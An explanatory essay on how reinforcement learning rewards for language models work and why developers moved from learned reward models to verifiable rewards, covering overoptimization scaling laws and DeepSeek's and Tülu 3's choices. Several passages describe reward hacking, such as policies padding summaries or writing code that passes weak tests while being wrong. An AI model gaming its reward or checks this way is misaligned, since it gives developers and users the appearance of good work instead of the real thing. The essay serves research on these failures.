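# What the turn to verifiable rewards shows about where learned rewards break

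## What are learned and verifiable rewards, and what changed in 2025?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its attempts and shifting it towards the kinds of attempt that score well. The score is called the reward. Developers of large language models use reinforcement learning in post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, to make the model more helpful or better at solving problems. For the chatbots of the early 2020s, the reward was usually a learned one, which came from a second neural network that developers had trained to predict human judgements. In 2025, developers of reasoning models, which write out long stretches of working before they answer, began to run their longest reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which an ordinary program computes by comparing an answer with a known one or by running code against tests. There are two quite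 different explanations for this change, and weighing them requires some knowledge of how both kinds of reward work.

### The training loop

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and therefore to every possible response to a prompt. The model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over responses, is called the policy. At each training step, the policy samples several responses to each prompt in a batch, a reward function gives each response a numerical score, and an optimizer adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less. The next step starts from the updated policy. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook, Lambert summarizes the recipe for reasoning models as the same cycle: sample answers, take gradient steps towards the correct ones,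 and repeat.

The training loop works the same way whatever produces the score. The score contains no information about why a response did well, so training reinforces any feature that raises it, including features nobody meant to reward.

### Rewards fitted to human preferences

Most people can say which of two explanations of opportunity cost they prefer, though few could give either one a score, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) relies on comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models. For these models, about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers split the rankings into pairs and used them to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single score.

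The pairs say only which response won, so the researchers needed a rule linking scores to choices. They used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives responses A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The formula turns that gap of 1 into a 73% chance that A wins. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to both scores would change nothing. The InstructGPT team therefore set the zero point separately, shifting the scores so that human-written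 demonstrations averaged zero.

A learned reward model inherits the noise in its data and adds errors of its own. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI project, researchers had people improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether the reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher in 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%. The model had learned something about quality, but it was also somewhat biased toward longer summaries.

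Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, distinguish outcome reward models, which score a whole solution, from process reward models, which score each step. They also distinguish networks that output only a number from generative reward models, which generate text and may write a critique before giving a verdict. Rubric rewards are a more recent variant, in which a language model usually judges a response against each item on a list of criteria. All of these are learned rewards because a neural network produces the score.

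### Proxy, gold and the KL penalty

Training maximizes a score called the proxy reward, which stands in for a quality called the gold reward, such as what careful human readers would prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) connects the two through Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Overoptimization is the stage of training when the proxy reward still rises but the gold reward falls.

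In an early example, the summarization project trained a range of policies against one reward model, some lightly and some heavily, and asked labelers to compare the output with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were anti-correlated with their preferences, so that higher scores went with worse summaries. A related term, reward hacking, means gaining reward by exploiting errors in the reward, without doing the intended task. A policy that padded its summaries because the reward model overrates length would be a mild case.

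Part of the explanation is that a reward model has seen only a finite sample of responses, mostly from early versions of the policy. As training changes the policy, it produces text unlike anything in that sample, and the reward model has to extrapolate, as Pan and colleagues point out. Researchers measure how far the policy has moved from the starting model by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. To estimate it, they sample responses from the trained policy and average the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the starting model. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a log ratio of 5 nats means that a response has become about 150 times as probable.

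RLHF usually puts a price on this movement, the KL penalty. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the full reward is

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy in training, $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model it started from, and $\beta$ the price. The InstructGPT team set $\beta$ to 0.02, so a response that had become 150 times as probable lost 0.1 from its score, a small charge next to the one-point gap in the example above. They added the penalty expressly to limit overoptimization. It has a second use, which the summarization researchers also had in mind: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single style of answer.

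### Rewards computed by a check

For some tasks nobody needs to predict a preference, because a program can test the response. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, a report on openly released models from the Allen Institute for AI, named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. They kept the RLHF objective, KL penalty included, and replaced the reward model with a verification function:

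$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if the response is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10 after pilot runs, though many later systems use 1. According to Lambert, the team first meant to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but "ground truth" suggests one right answer, and a programming task or an instruction can have many acceptable answers as long as a function can check them.

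His textbook gives two examples. In the first, the policy is asked for the sum of all primes below 20, and it writes out its working and puts the final answer in a box. A short script ignores the working, compares the boxed answer with 77, and returns 1 if they match. In the second, the policy is asked for a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, and the checker runs the function on the inputs 0, 1 and 10 to test whether it returns 0, 1 and 55. The reward for code is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails, though some developers give partial credit. Tülu 3 added a third type of task, instructions with a constraint that a program can check, such as a length limit. These made up half of its roughly 30,000 training prompts, and school and competition mathematics made up the rest.

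The verifier is whatever determines whether a response passes. A rule-based verifier is a program, like the two above. A model-based verifier is a neural network that judges, for instance, whether two differently written answers mean the same thing. Its output counts as a learned reward even though it compares the response with a known answer.

Verifiers make two kinds of error. A false negative is a correct response that the verifier rejects. While developing their mathematics tests, Lambert and colleagues found that looking for the final answer in three places instead of one sometimes raised a model's reported score by up to 10 points, because models had solved problems correctly but written the answers in the wrong format. A false positive is a wrong response that the verifier accepts. A function that returned 0, 1 and 55 for the three Fibonacci inputs, and nonsense for every other number,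 would earn full reward. So a verifiable reward is also a proxy, and what matters is how far it can differ from the gold reward and how easily a model can learn to exploit the difference during training.

The Tülu 3 team ran into one form of the problem straight away. When they lowered the KL penalty, letting the policy move further from the initial model, its average score across all their benchmarks usually dropped. They called this overoptimization too. It can happen even when the policy hasn't fooled the checker, because a policy can get better at school arithmetic while getting worse at things the reward doesn't measure.

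Most of the reasoning models discussed here learned from such scores through group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of responses. The algorithm gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 responses pass and score 1 while the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass then gets an advantage of +1.73, which raises its probability, and each failure gets −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the group contributes almost nothing to learning. *RePO* (2025) highlights this weakness for problems that are too easy or too hard.

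GRPO and verifiable rewards often appear together, but they are separate ideas. DeepSeek's researchers introduced GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) with a learned reward model, although they were training on mathematics problems and had used answer checks to label the reward model's training data. They suspected that a fixed reward model would stop being good enough as the policy improved, and experimented with retraining it during training. The Tülu 3 team used verifiable rewards with PPO, the older algorithm that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT.

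### The change

Classic RLHF was a short final stage of training. The InstructGPT runs used 256,000 sampled responses in batches of 512, or 500 steps. The verifiable-reward stage in Tülu 3, published in November 2024, was also modest. It came last, after training on demonstrations and preferences, and raised the smallest model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 84.3% to 87.6%. The 70-billion-parameter model, which already scored 93.5%, did not improve.

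OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. In January 2025, DeepSeek released a comparable model and described how it had trained it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports on an experimental version trained for 10,400 steps on rule-based rewards alone. The company left out neural reward models because of reward hacking and the resources needed to retrain them. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

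Other developers followed within months. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025, and says that a training run for one of these models, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3.1 Think, took nearly four weeks on 220 GPUs. By 2026 verifiable rewards had become more important than learned ones. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the chip company NVIDIA describes training on verifiable rewards, across many kinds of task at once, as the primary stage of its reinforcement learning.

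Learned rewards stayed in use for chat, writing and safety, but their form has changed. DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 preference pairs and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with labelled responses, and used both to train the final R1. NVIDIA finishes Nemotron 3 Super with a separate round of RLHF to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA replaced the Bradley-Terry reward model with a generative one, which it said generalizes better and is harder to hack. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek no longer uses scalar reward models. Programs and test cases score the tasks that are easy to verify, and the model being trained judges its own responses to the others using rubrics.

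The shift was therefore limited to the longest training runs, on tasks where results could be checked. Those tasks differ from chat and writing in several ways, so the history fits two explanations. The overoptimization explanation is that developers turned to verifiable rewards because learned rewards fail under long, heavy training. The cost explanation is that they did so because checkable tasks were cheaper to score and gave cleaner signals.

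## What reasons did developers give for dropping reward models?

The most often cited explanation comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025), which gives one sentence on why DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental version of its reasoning model, without a neural reward model. The researchers had found that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale reinforcement learning, and they added that retraining one takes extra resources and complicates the training pipeline. They did not indicate which reason mattered more to them.

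The two reasons are connected. A reward model that never changes is fairly simple to use, since each response needs only one pass through the network. Developers retrain a reward model when the policy has begun to produce responses that the model scores inaccurately, which means that much of the work of retraining is repairing overoptimization. DeepSeek's researchers had tried retraining a reward model for DeepSeekMath a year earlier. They may well have thought that a learned reward could last through a long training run if they kept updating it, and decided that the updates weren't worth the effort.

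Some of the complication is engineering. DeepSeek described its training system in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the version of the paper published in *Nature*. Each round, the system has to load any reward model into GPU memory, run it over the new responses, and unload it to make room for the next phase. Answer matchers and code runners need no GPU memory. They can be slow, but the system runs them in the background while the GPUs do other work.

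The wording became firmer between the two versions. In January, "may suffer" could have been a general worry taken from earlier research. The revised *DeepSeek-R1* reports the researchers' own observation that neural reward models are susceptible to reward hacking. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the team clarified a number of technical details in response to peer reviewers. The revision also came with training figures and a plot of one case of reward hacking, so readers can check how much the observation supports.

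### How long DeepSeek used each kind of reward

According to the supplement, R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps on rule-based rewards took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, which would have cost roughly $202,000 at rental prices. DeepSeek also trained two smaller models, with 32 billion and 7 billion parameters, the same way for about 10,000 steps each. The 32-billion-parameter run used 512 responses per step, the same batch size as InstructGPT, and sampled more than 5 million responses in total, compared with InstructGPT's 256,000.

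The KL penalty was also much looser in these runs than in classic RLHF. DeepSeek's researchers expected the policy to move a long way over thousands of steps and wanted to leave it room to explore. In the 32-billion-parameter run, they set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001, against InstructGPT's 0.02, though the two algorithms apply the penalty differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. More importantly, they replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained only recent movement and didn't limit how far the policy could drift over the whole run.

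An answer check can tolerate increasingly strange working, because 77 is still the right sum. A reward model fitted to a finite sample of responses would have had to extrapolate further and further from that sample, with little to keep its scores accurate. This is probably the best argument for the overoptimization explanation in DeepSeek's case, but it is hypothetical, and DeepSeek did not publish an experiment that tests it.

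DeepSeek did use learned rewards to train the final R1 model, but limited them. After a first round of reinforcement learning on rule-based rewards and another round of fine-tuning, R1 had a second reinforcement learning stage of 1,700 steps. This stage used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic throughout. DeepSeek added general prompts and preference rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with the preference reward could lead to reward hacking.

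That decision is more informative than the sentence about R1-Zero because DeepSeek had already trained the reward model and built it into the pipeline. Running it for all 1,700 steps would have used more compute, but DeepSeek gave reward hacking as its reason for the limit and did not mention compute.

DeepSeek trained the helpfulness reward model, a fairly ordinary one, on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, had chosen the better response in each pair, so the reward model was learning to predict another language model's preferences. DeepSeek instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, then compare the two responses for helpfulness, relevance and concision, and give one of five verdicts, ranging from "significantly better" for one response to the same for the other. During R1's training, the reward model scored only the summary at the end of each response,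 because DeepSeek did not want it to interfere with the reasoning.

Used this briefly, the learned reward seems to have worked. Over the second stage, R1's score rose by about 25 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 and 17 points on Arena-Hard, two tests in which a language model compares chat responses. Its coding held up while training still included the programmed rewards for code. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it went from solving 81.4% of medium problems to 83.5%, and from 33.2% of hard ones to 34.4%. These scores cover the whole stage, so they can't isolate the effect of the 400 steps with preference rewards. A model-judged test may also share some of the biases of a reward model trained on another model's judgements.

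### What the reward hacking plot measures

The plot in the supplement covers a training run of about 700 steps with the helpfulness reward model. As the reward rises, the model solves a smaller share of problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, in one attempt. The axis for that share runs from 28% to 36%, so the decline is at most 8 percentage points. DeepSeek presents this as reward hacking. It says the policy learned to produce responses that the reward model rated highly but that diverged from what people want, and that its performance on complex reasoning got worse.

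DeepSeek's results do not establish overoptimization, in which the gold reward falls as the learned reward rises. The gold reward here is how helpful the responses are to users. DeepSeek built the reward model from non-reasoning prompts, but the decline it measured was in programming contest performance. To show that the reward had failed on its own task, the researchers would have needed to ask people whether responses from early or late in the run were more helpful, which is essentially what OpenAI's summarization team did in 2020. DeepSeek published no such comparison.

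The Codeforces score could have fallen for at least two reasons. The policy may have learned habits that exploit the reward model's errors, such as a confident style with less careful working, and carried them over to code. Or training on chat may have weakened a skill that the reward didn't measure, which could happen even if every helpfulness score were correct. The InstructGPT team had seen this kind of loss and called it an alignment tax. Their new model's scores fell on some public reading and translation tests, even though labelers clearly preferred its responses.

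Another experiment in the supplement makes the second possibility more plausible. R1-Zero tended to mix Chinese and English in its reasoning, so when training R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. A program can count these words, so there is no reward model to exploit. When the researchers tested this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model for about 5,000 steps, the language stayed consistent and mathematics scores stayed about the same, but coding scores dropped slightly. Although a reward for correct answers was still in place, the result shows that a drop in coding scores alone is not evidence that a learned reward has broken.

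The plot is good evidence that training on a helpfulness reward should be kept short if the model also has to write code. It is much weaker evidence about R1-Zero. Stronger evidence would require a run in which a reward model scored mathematics for thousands of steps while DeepSeek tracked the true accuracy with an answer check, and neither version of the paper includes one.

DeepSeek's researchers also thought that some neural rewards were robust. In their discussion of verifiers, they said that both rule-based rewards and a language model that compares a response with a known correct answer had proved robust against reward hacking. Such a model is a learned reward in the sense used here. They found that it judged well when the correct answer was a phrase or a sentence, but generalized poorly to long-form writing, where correctness is more subjective. They used DeepSeek-V3 as such a judge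 to help select about 600,000 reasoning examples for fine-tuning.

So DeepSeek saw the danger in networks that score open-ended quality with no answer to compare against. In the limitations section of the revised *DeepSeek-R1*, the researchers wrote that rewards assigned by a model become easier to exploit as training progresses, and that dependable rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. They left large-scale reinforcement learning on those tasks as an open problem.

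DeepSeek's choice of tasks fits the cost explanation as well as it fits the reward hacking one. R1's reasoning data consisted of mathematics with a definite final answer, programming problems with tests, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it was hard to determine whether they were correct. A proof is no more open to reward hacking than an equation if someone can check it reliably, but in early 2025 nobody could do that cheaply for proofs in ordinary prose.

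### The case against process rewards

DeepSeek was more emphatic about process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In a section on unsuccessful attempts, included in both versions, the researchers listed three problems. Steps are hard to define in general reasoning. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels don't scale. Finally, a model-based process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and it brings the familiar problems of retraining and a more complicated pipeline.

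The first two problems concern the price and quality of labels and have little to do with optimization pressure. Long reasoning makes both worse. Suppose a model tries an approach, notices that it fails and starts again. The abandoned lines contain an error, but they may have been necessary for finding the right approach, so two careful labelers could disagree about how to score them. DeepSeek made a related point about the value model in PPO, a network that predicts from a partial response how much reward the complete one will earn. The longer a model reasons, the more often it revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes that prediction harder.

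The claim about reward hacking is the strongest in the paper, since "inevitably" goes well beyond "may suffer". DeepSeek cited Gao, Schulman and Hilton's work on overoptimization in support, but showed no process reward run of its own. Gao and his colleagues studied reward models that score a complete response. Extending their result to step-by-step scores is reasonable, since both kinds of reward model are networks with exploitable errors, but other teams' controlled tests of process rewards are better evidence.

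The researchers considered process reward models good at ranking finished responses or guiding a search, but thought their advantages in large-scale reinforcement learning were too small to justify the extra computation. They also cautioned that this did not mean the approach could never work. The difference between ranking and training fits the overoptimization explanation. Choosing the best of 16 responses exploits an error in the score only if one of the 16 happens to benefit from it, whereas training makes any response that benefits from the error more common at the next step.

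### DeepSeek's earlier preference for a learned reward

Seven months before R1, DeepSeek had made the opposite choice for code. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) describes a programming model that the company also trained with GRPO. Instead of rewarding the model directly for passing tests, the researchers trained a reward model on the test results and used its predictions. They worried that many problems had too few tests to cover every case, which would make a pass or fail a noisy signal. On two internal sets of LeetCode problems, the learned reward clearly outperformed the raw signal, and they used it in all their later experiments. They described it as more robust and better at generalizing.

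This result suggests that learned rewards are not always worse. The reward model gave a better training signal than the tests it had learned from and replaced, presumably because it compensated for some of their gaps. A network trained on thousands of other programs may give a wrong program a low score even if that program happens to pass three weak tests.

Several things could explain why DeepSeek changed its mind. The later runs were very long, and an advantage early in training may not last for 10,000 steps. The tests also improved. For R1's initial fine-tuning data, DeepSeek collected 7,655 competition problems whose official tests were not public, and had a language model write programs that generate test inputs. The researchers threw out any test that correct solutions failed, then selected tests that exposed known wrong solutions. With better tests, there is much less reason to smooth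 the results with a reward model, whether or not it would eventually have been hacked.

### What the Tülu 3 team found

In a small experiment for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues trained a model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using either the verifiable reward alone or that reward plus the score from a general reward model. They repeated the comparison with six strengths of KL penalty, from 0.1 down to 0.001. They concluded that the reward model's scores should be left out, because the verifiable reward alone gave better results on GSM8K and adding the scores seemed to introduce noise, especially in the average over all the team's benchmarks.

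People sometimes cite this result as evidence of reward hacking, but the researchers did not describe it that way. The runs were short even by the standards of InstructGPT, typically using 100,000 responses in batches of 224, or about 450 steps. Policies that moved further usually had lower average scores in the team's experiments, but in this comparison the policy with the largest KL divergence had the highest, which is the opposite of what overoptimization should produce. A simpler interpretation is that a general reward model adds little when a program can already check the answer, and that its scoring of style and tone interferes with that signal. This supports the part of the cost explanation about clean signals.

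The team did find another use for the general reward model. They trained with PPO, which needs a value model, and got the best results by initializing the value model from the reward model. A value model's errors can make learning slower or less stable, but they don't change which answers earn a reward. So the reward model was useful as long as the policy wasn't trained to maximize its score.

The same researchers dropped the reward model from preference training, an earlier stage of the Tülu 3 recipe, mainly to save money. Reward hacking was not among their reasons. They compared PPO, using a reward model, with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO did about as well, or slightly better, in a small fraction of the computing time.

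### Karpathy's account

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who left in early 2024, gave the best-known version of the overoptimization explanation. In an August 2024 post, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Karpathy called the reward model "just a vibe check". He said it scores what human raters tend to like, not whether the problem is solved. Developers can't run RLHF for long, he argued, because the policy soon learns to exploit the reward model. He contrasted this with winning a game, where the reward is real. He also noted that an objective reward for summarizing an article or telling a joke would be hard to write.

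In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) described supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as thin, short stages of training. In his view, verifiable rewards allowed much longer optimization because they were "non-gameable".

In the next sentence he gave an economic reason. Training on verifiable rewards added so much capability per dollar that laboratories gave it computing power they had meant to use for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. As a result, he wrote, models stayed about the same size in 2025 while their reinforcement learning runs became much longer. The two reasons are compatible, because a longer run is worth the money only if the model keeps improving, which it would not have done with a reward that broke after 500 steps. But the high returns could also come from the tasks. If mathematics and code problems teach a model to reason in a way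 that chat does not, developers would have spent more on them even if reward models never broke.

Karpathy also noted that benchmarks are almost always verifiable, because someone has to be able to score them, so developers can build training tasks that resemble them. Training with verifiable rewards therefore improves the scores that companies publish. He gave this as a reason to distrust benchmarks, but it also helps explain why companies invested in verifiable rewards.

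His account is useful as an informed summary of what people in the field believed, but it contains no measurements, and he was describing the choices of companies he did not work for. "Non-gameable" is also too strong, since a wrong function could pass the three-input Fibonacci test.

### Where the two explanations predict different results

We can't tell from these statements which explanation is right, because DeepSeek and Karpathy each gave both reasons, and in most cases where developers dropped a reward model, they were also changing the tasks, the length of training or the quality of the tests. But the explanations imply different results when those things vary separately.

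Suppose researchers train two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one with an answer check and the other with a reward model, and track the true accuracy of both. If learned rewards fail under heavy optimization, the copy trained on the reward model should improve for a while and then get worse, even as its reward continues to rise, and longer training should widen the gap between the copies. If the main problem is cost and noise, the copy trained on the reward model should do worse from the start, the gap should stay about the same, and a good enough reward model should close it. A reward model has closed the gap in at least one case. In *CodeScaler* (2026), one trained on verified solutions worked better than test execution as the reward for a set of 24,000 programming problems, though two other reward models did not. This advantage counts against the overoptimization explanation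 only if it persists in a long training run.

Checking programs that accept some wrong answers offer another way to test whether learned rewards are especially fragile. If these programs hold up in long training while reward models collapse, learned rewards are especially fragile. If policies find and exploit loopholes in both, how easily a policy can reach an error that earns reward matters more than whether the error is in a network or a script. The simplest form of the cost explanation treats a checker's mistakes as noise, which should slow learning but not steadily teach the policy to do the wrong thing.

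The explanations also lead to different predictions about what developers will do as language models become cheap and competent judges. If developers avoided learned rewards mainly because they were expensive and noisy, they should bring them back into their longest runs once judges are cheaper and better. If they avoided them because of overoptimization, they should still use cheap judges only in short stages, or in long ones with protection, such as a reference answer to compare against or regular retraining. Cheaper judges also make that protection more affordable, so the return of learned rewards would favor the cost explanation only if developers ran them for thousands of steps without such protection.

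## What do overoptimization scaling laws predict for long training runs?

In small experiments, researchers have measured how a policy's quality rises and then falls as it trains on a learned reward. They have fitted formulas, called scaling laws, that relate quality to how far training has moved the policy and to the reward model's size and training data. These laws give some idea of how soon a reward model should fail and what it would take to postpone the failure, though they don't explain why DeepSeek chose an answer check.

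### The rise and fall of the gold reward

Gao and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of overoptimization in 2022. They needed far more quality ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they replaced human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and used its score as the gold reward. They had this model label the higher-scoring response as preferred in each of 100,000 pairs, and set aside 10% of the pairs for testing. They then trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked the policies' gold scores.

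They optimized against the proxy in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The second was best-of-n sampling, which doesn't change the policy's weights. It samples n responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence between best-of-n output and the policy's ordinary output is approximately $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000.

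The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, so the researchers used that square root as their measure of distance, $d$. For the gain in gold reward over the starting policy, they found that one formula fitted best-of-n sampling and another fitted reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

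In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the policy improves at first and $\beta$ how quickly the improvement wears off. The researchers fitted separate values for each method and each reward model. They chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is flawed at the start of training, where its slope is infinite.

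The peak of the reinforcement learning curve is where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - \beta \log d - \beta$, so at the peak $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$, or

$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$$

Substituting this into the formula gives a gain of $\beta d_{\text{peak}}$ at the peak. The gain returns to zero at $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, where $d$ is $e$ times $d_{\text{peak}}$. A policy has therefore lost everything it gained once its KL divergence reaches $e^2$, or about 7.4, times its value at the peak, whatever the coefficients are.

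With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.3$, which are illustrative values and not the paper's, the gain peaks at 1.6 when $d = 5.3$, or about 28 nats. The policy makes half of that gain within the first nat. By 100 nats the gain has shrunk to 1.1, and at about 207 nats it is zero. Training beyond that point leaves the policy worse than it started, even though the proxy score may still be rising.

Since the peak depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$, small changes in $\beta$ move it a long way. The next table keeps $\alpha$ at 0.8.

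| β | KL at the peak (nats) | Gain at the peak | KL where the gain is zero (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 28 | 1.6 | 207 |
| 0.25 | 81 | 2.3 | 602 |
| 0.20 | 403 | 4.0 | 2,981 |

The formula also roughly predicts when a run would lose its gain. In Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, the divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so $d$ grew in proportion to the steps. If that pattern continued, a run that peaked at step 500 would have lost its whole gain by about step 1,360. A run as long as R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, if trained on a fixed reward model, would finish with some gain only if it peaked after about step 3,800. This is a long extrapolation from a different algorithm and much smaller models, but it shows why run length matters so much to the overoptimization explanation, since a reward model could be adequate for InstructGPT's 500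 steps and useless for a run as long as R1-Zero's.

### What moves the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the true reward began to fall. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every size of reward model in reinforcement learning, while $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. Larger reward models therefore correspond to lower rows in the table.

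Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons also led to higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the researchers did not find a simple formula for the effect.

The size of the policy made little difference, which is surprising because a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's errors sooner. When the researchers compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the larger one gained less from training because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The researchers compared only these two sizes and thought a wider comparison might reveal other trends.

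The KL penalty acted much like early stopping. At any given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had about the same gold score as policies trained without it, but the penalized policies stopped diverging sooner. A developer who knows where the gold score peaks can therefore use the penalty to hold a policy near that point, but in these experiments the penalty did not raise the peak. The researchers cautioned that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

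That leaves retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, which DeepSeek considered too expensive and complicated. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a developer divides the distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each. Each stage covers a distance of $d/k$ and starts again at the steep part of the curve. Adding up the $k$ gains produces

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

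Using $k$ reward models in turn makes the peak $k$ times as high and $k$ times as far away, where distance is the square root of the KL divergence. With the illustrative coefficients, four reward models would move the peak from 28 nats to about 450 and raise the gain from 1.6 to 6.4.

This calculation assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expected it to break down when the stages became very short. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports simulations of repeated retraining, again with a gold reward model. Overoptimization lessened with each round as the reward models came closer to the gold one, but it never disappeared, and the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Retraining helps, but a developer probably couldn't keep a run going for 10,000 steps just by retraining often enough.

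### Overoptimization without a reward model

Direct alignment algorithms, such as the DPO that the Tülu 3 team used, have no separate reward model. They train the policy to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the rejected one. If neural reward models were the only cause of overoptimization, these algorithms should not overoptimize.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports that direct alignment algorithms also overoptimize. The researchers trained models of 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the models moved further from their starting point, their win rate rose and then fell. With loose constraints, most runs peaked after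 a quarter of one pass through the data. Larger models declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these curves well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in $d$ (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about equally well. The difference matters for long runs because the best-of-n formula predicts that the gain vanishes at 4 times the KL divergence of the peak, while the reinforcement learning formula predicts 7.4 times. Data from around the peak can't show which formula is right at larger KL divergences.

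Rafailov and colleagues traced the problem to how little a finite set of preferences determines. Their simplest example has three possible responses and two labels, which contradict each other about which of the first two responses is better. The third response never appears in the data. DPO's training loss is lowest whenever the first two responses are equally likely, so a policy that gives each a probability of 50% is optimal, but so is a policy that always produces the third. Real preference data also omits almost all possible responses.

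This result weakens any version of the overoptimization explanation that blames reward networks themselves, because a policy can overoptimize a fixed set of preferences without a reward network.

### How much a set of comparisons can teach

Gao and colleagues left open exactly how the amount of preference data limits the gain. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived an answer from a simplified model. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

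$$\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$$

The smaller of $K$ and $\log M$ sets the limit. When $K$ is small, the policy hasn't moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons, and once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, the comparisons have no more information to use.

In the simplified model, each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The comparisons are fixed before the prompt arrives. The proof gives two upper limits on the gain, both of which can be understood intuitively in terms of picking the best of a random sample. For large $N$, the best of $N$ draws from a normal distribution is about $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log N}$ above average.

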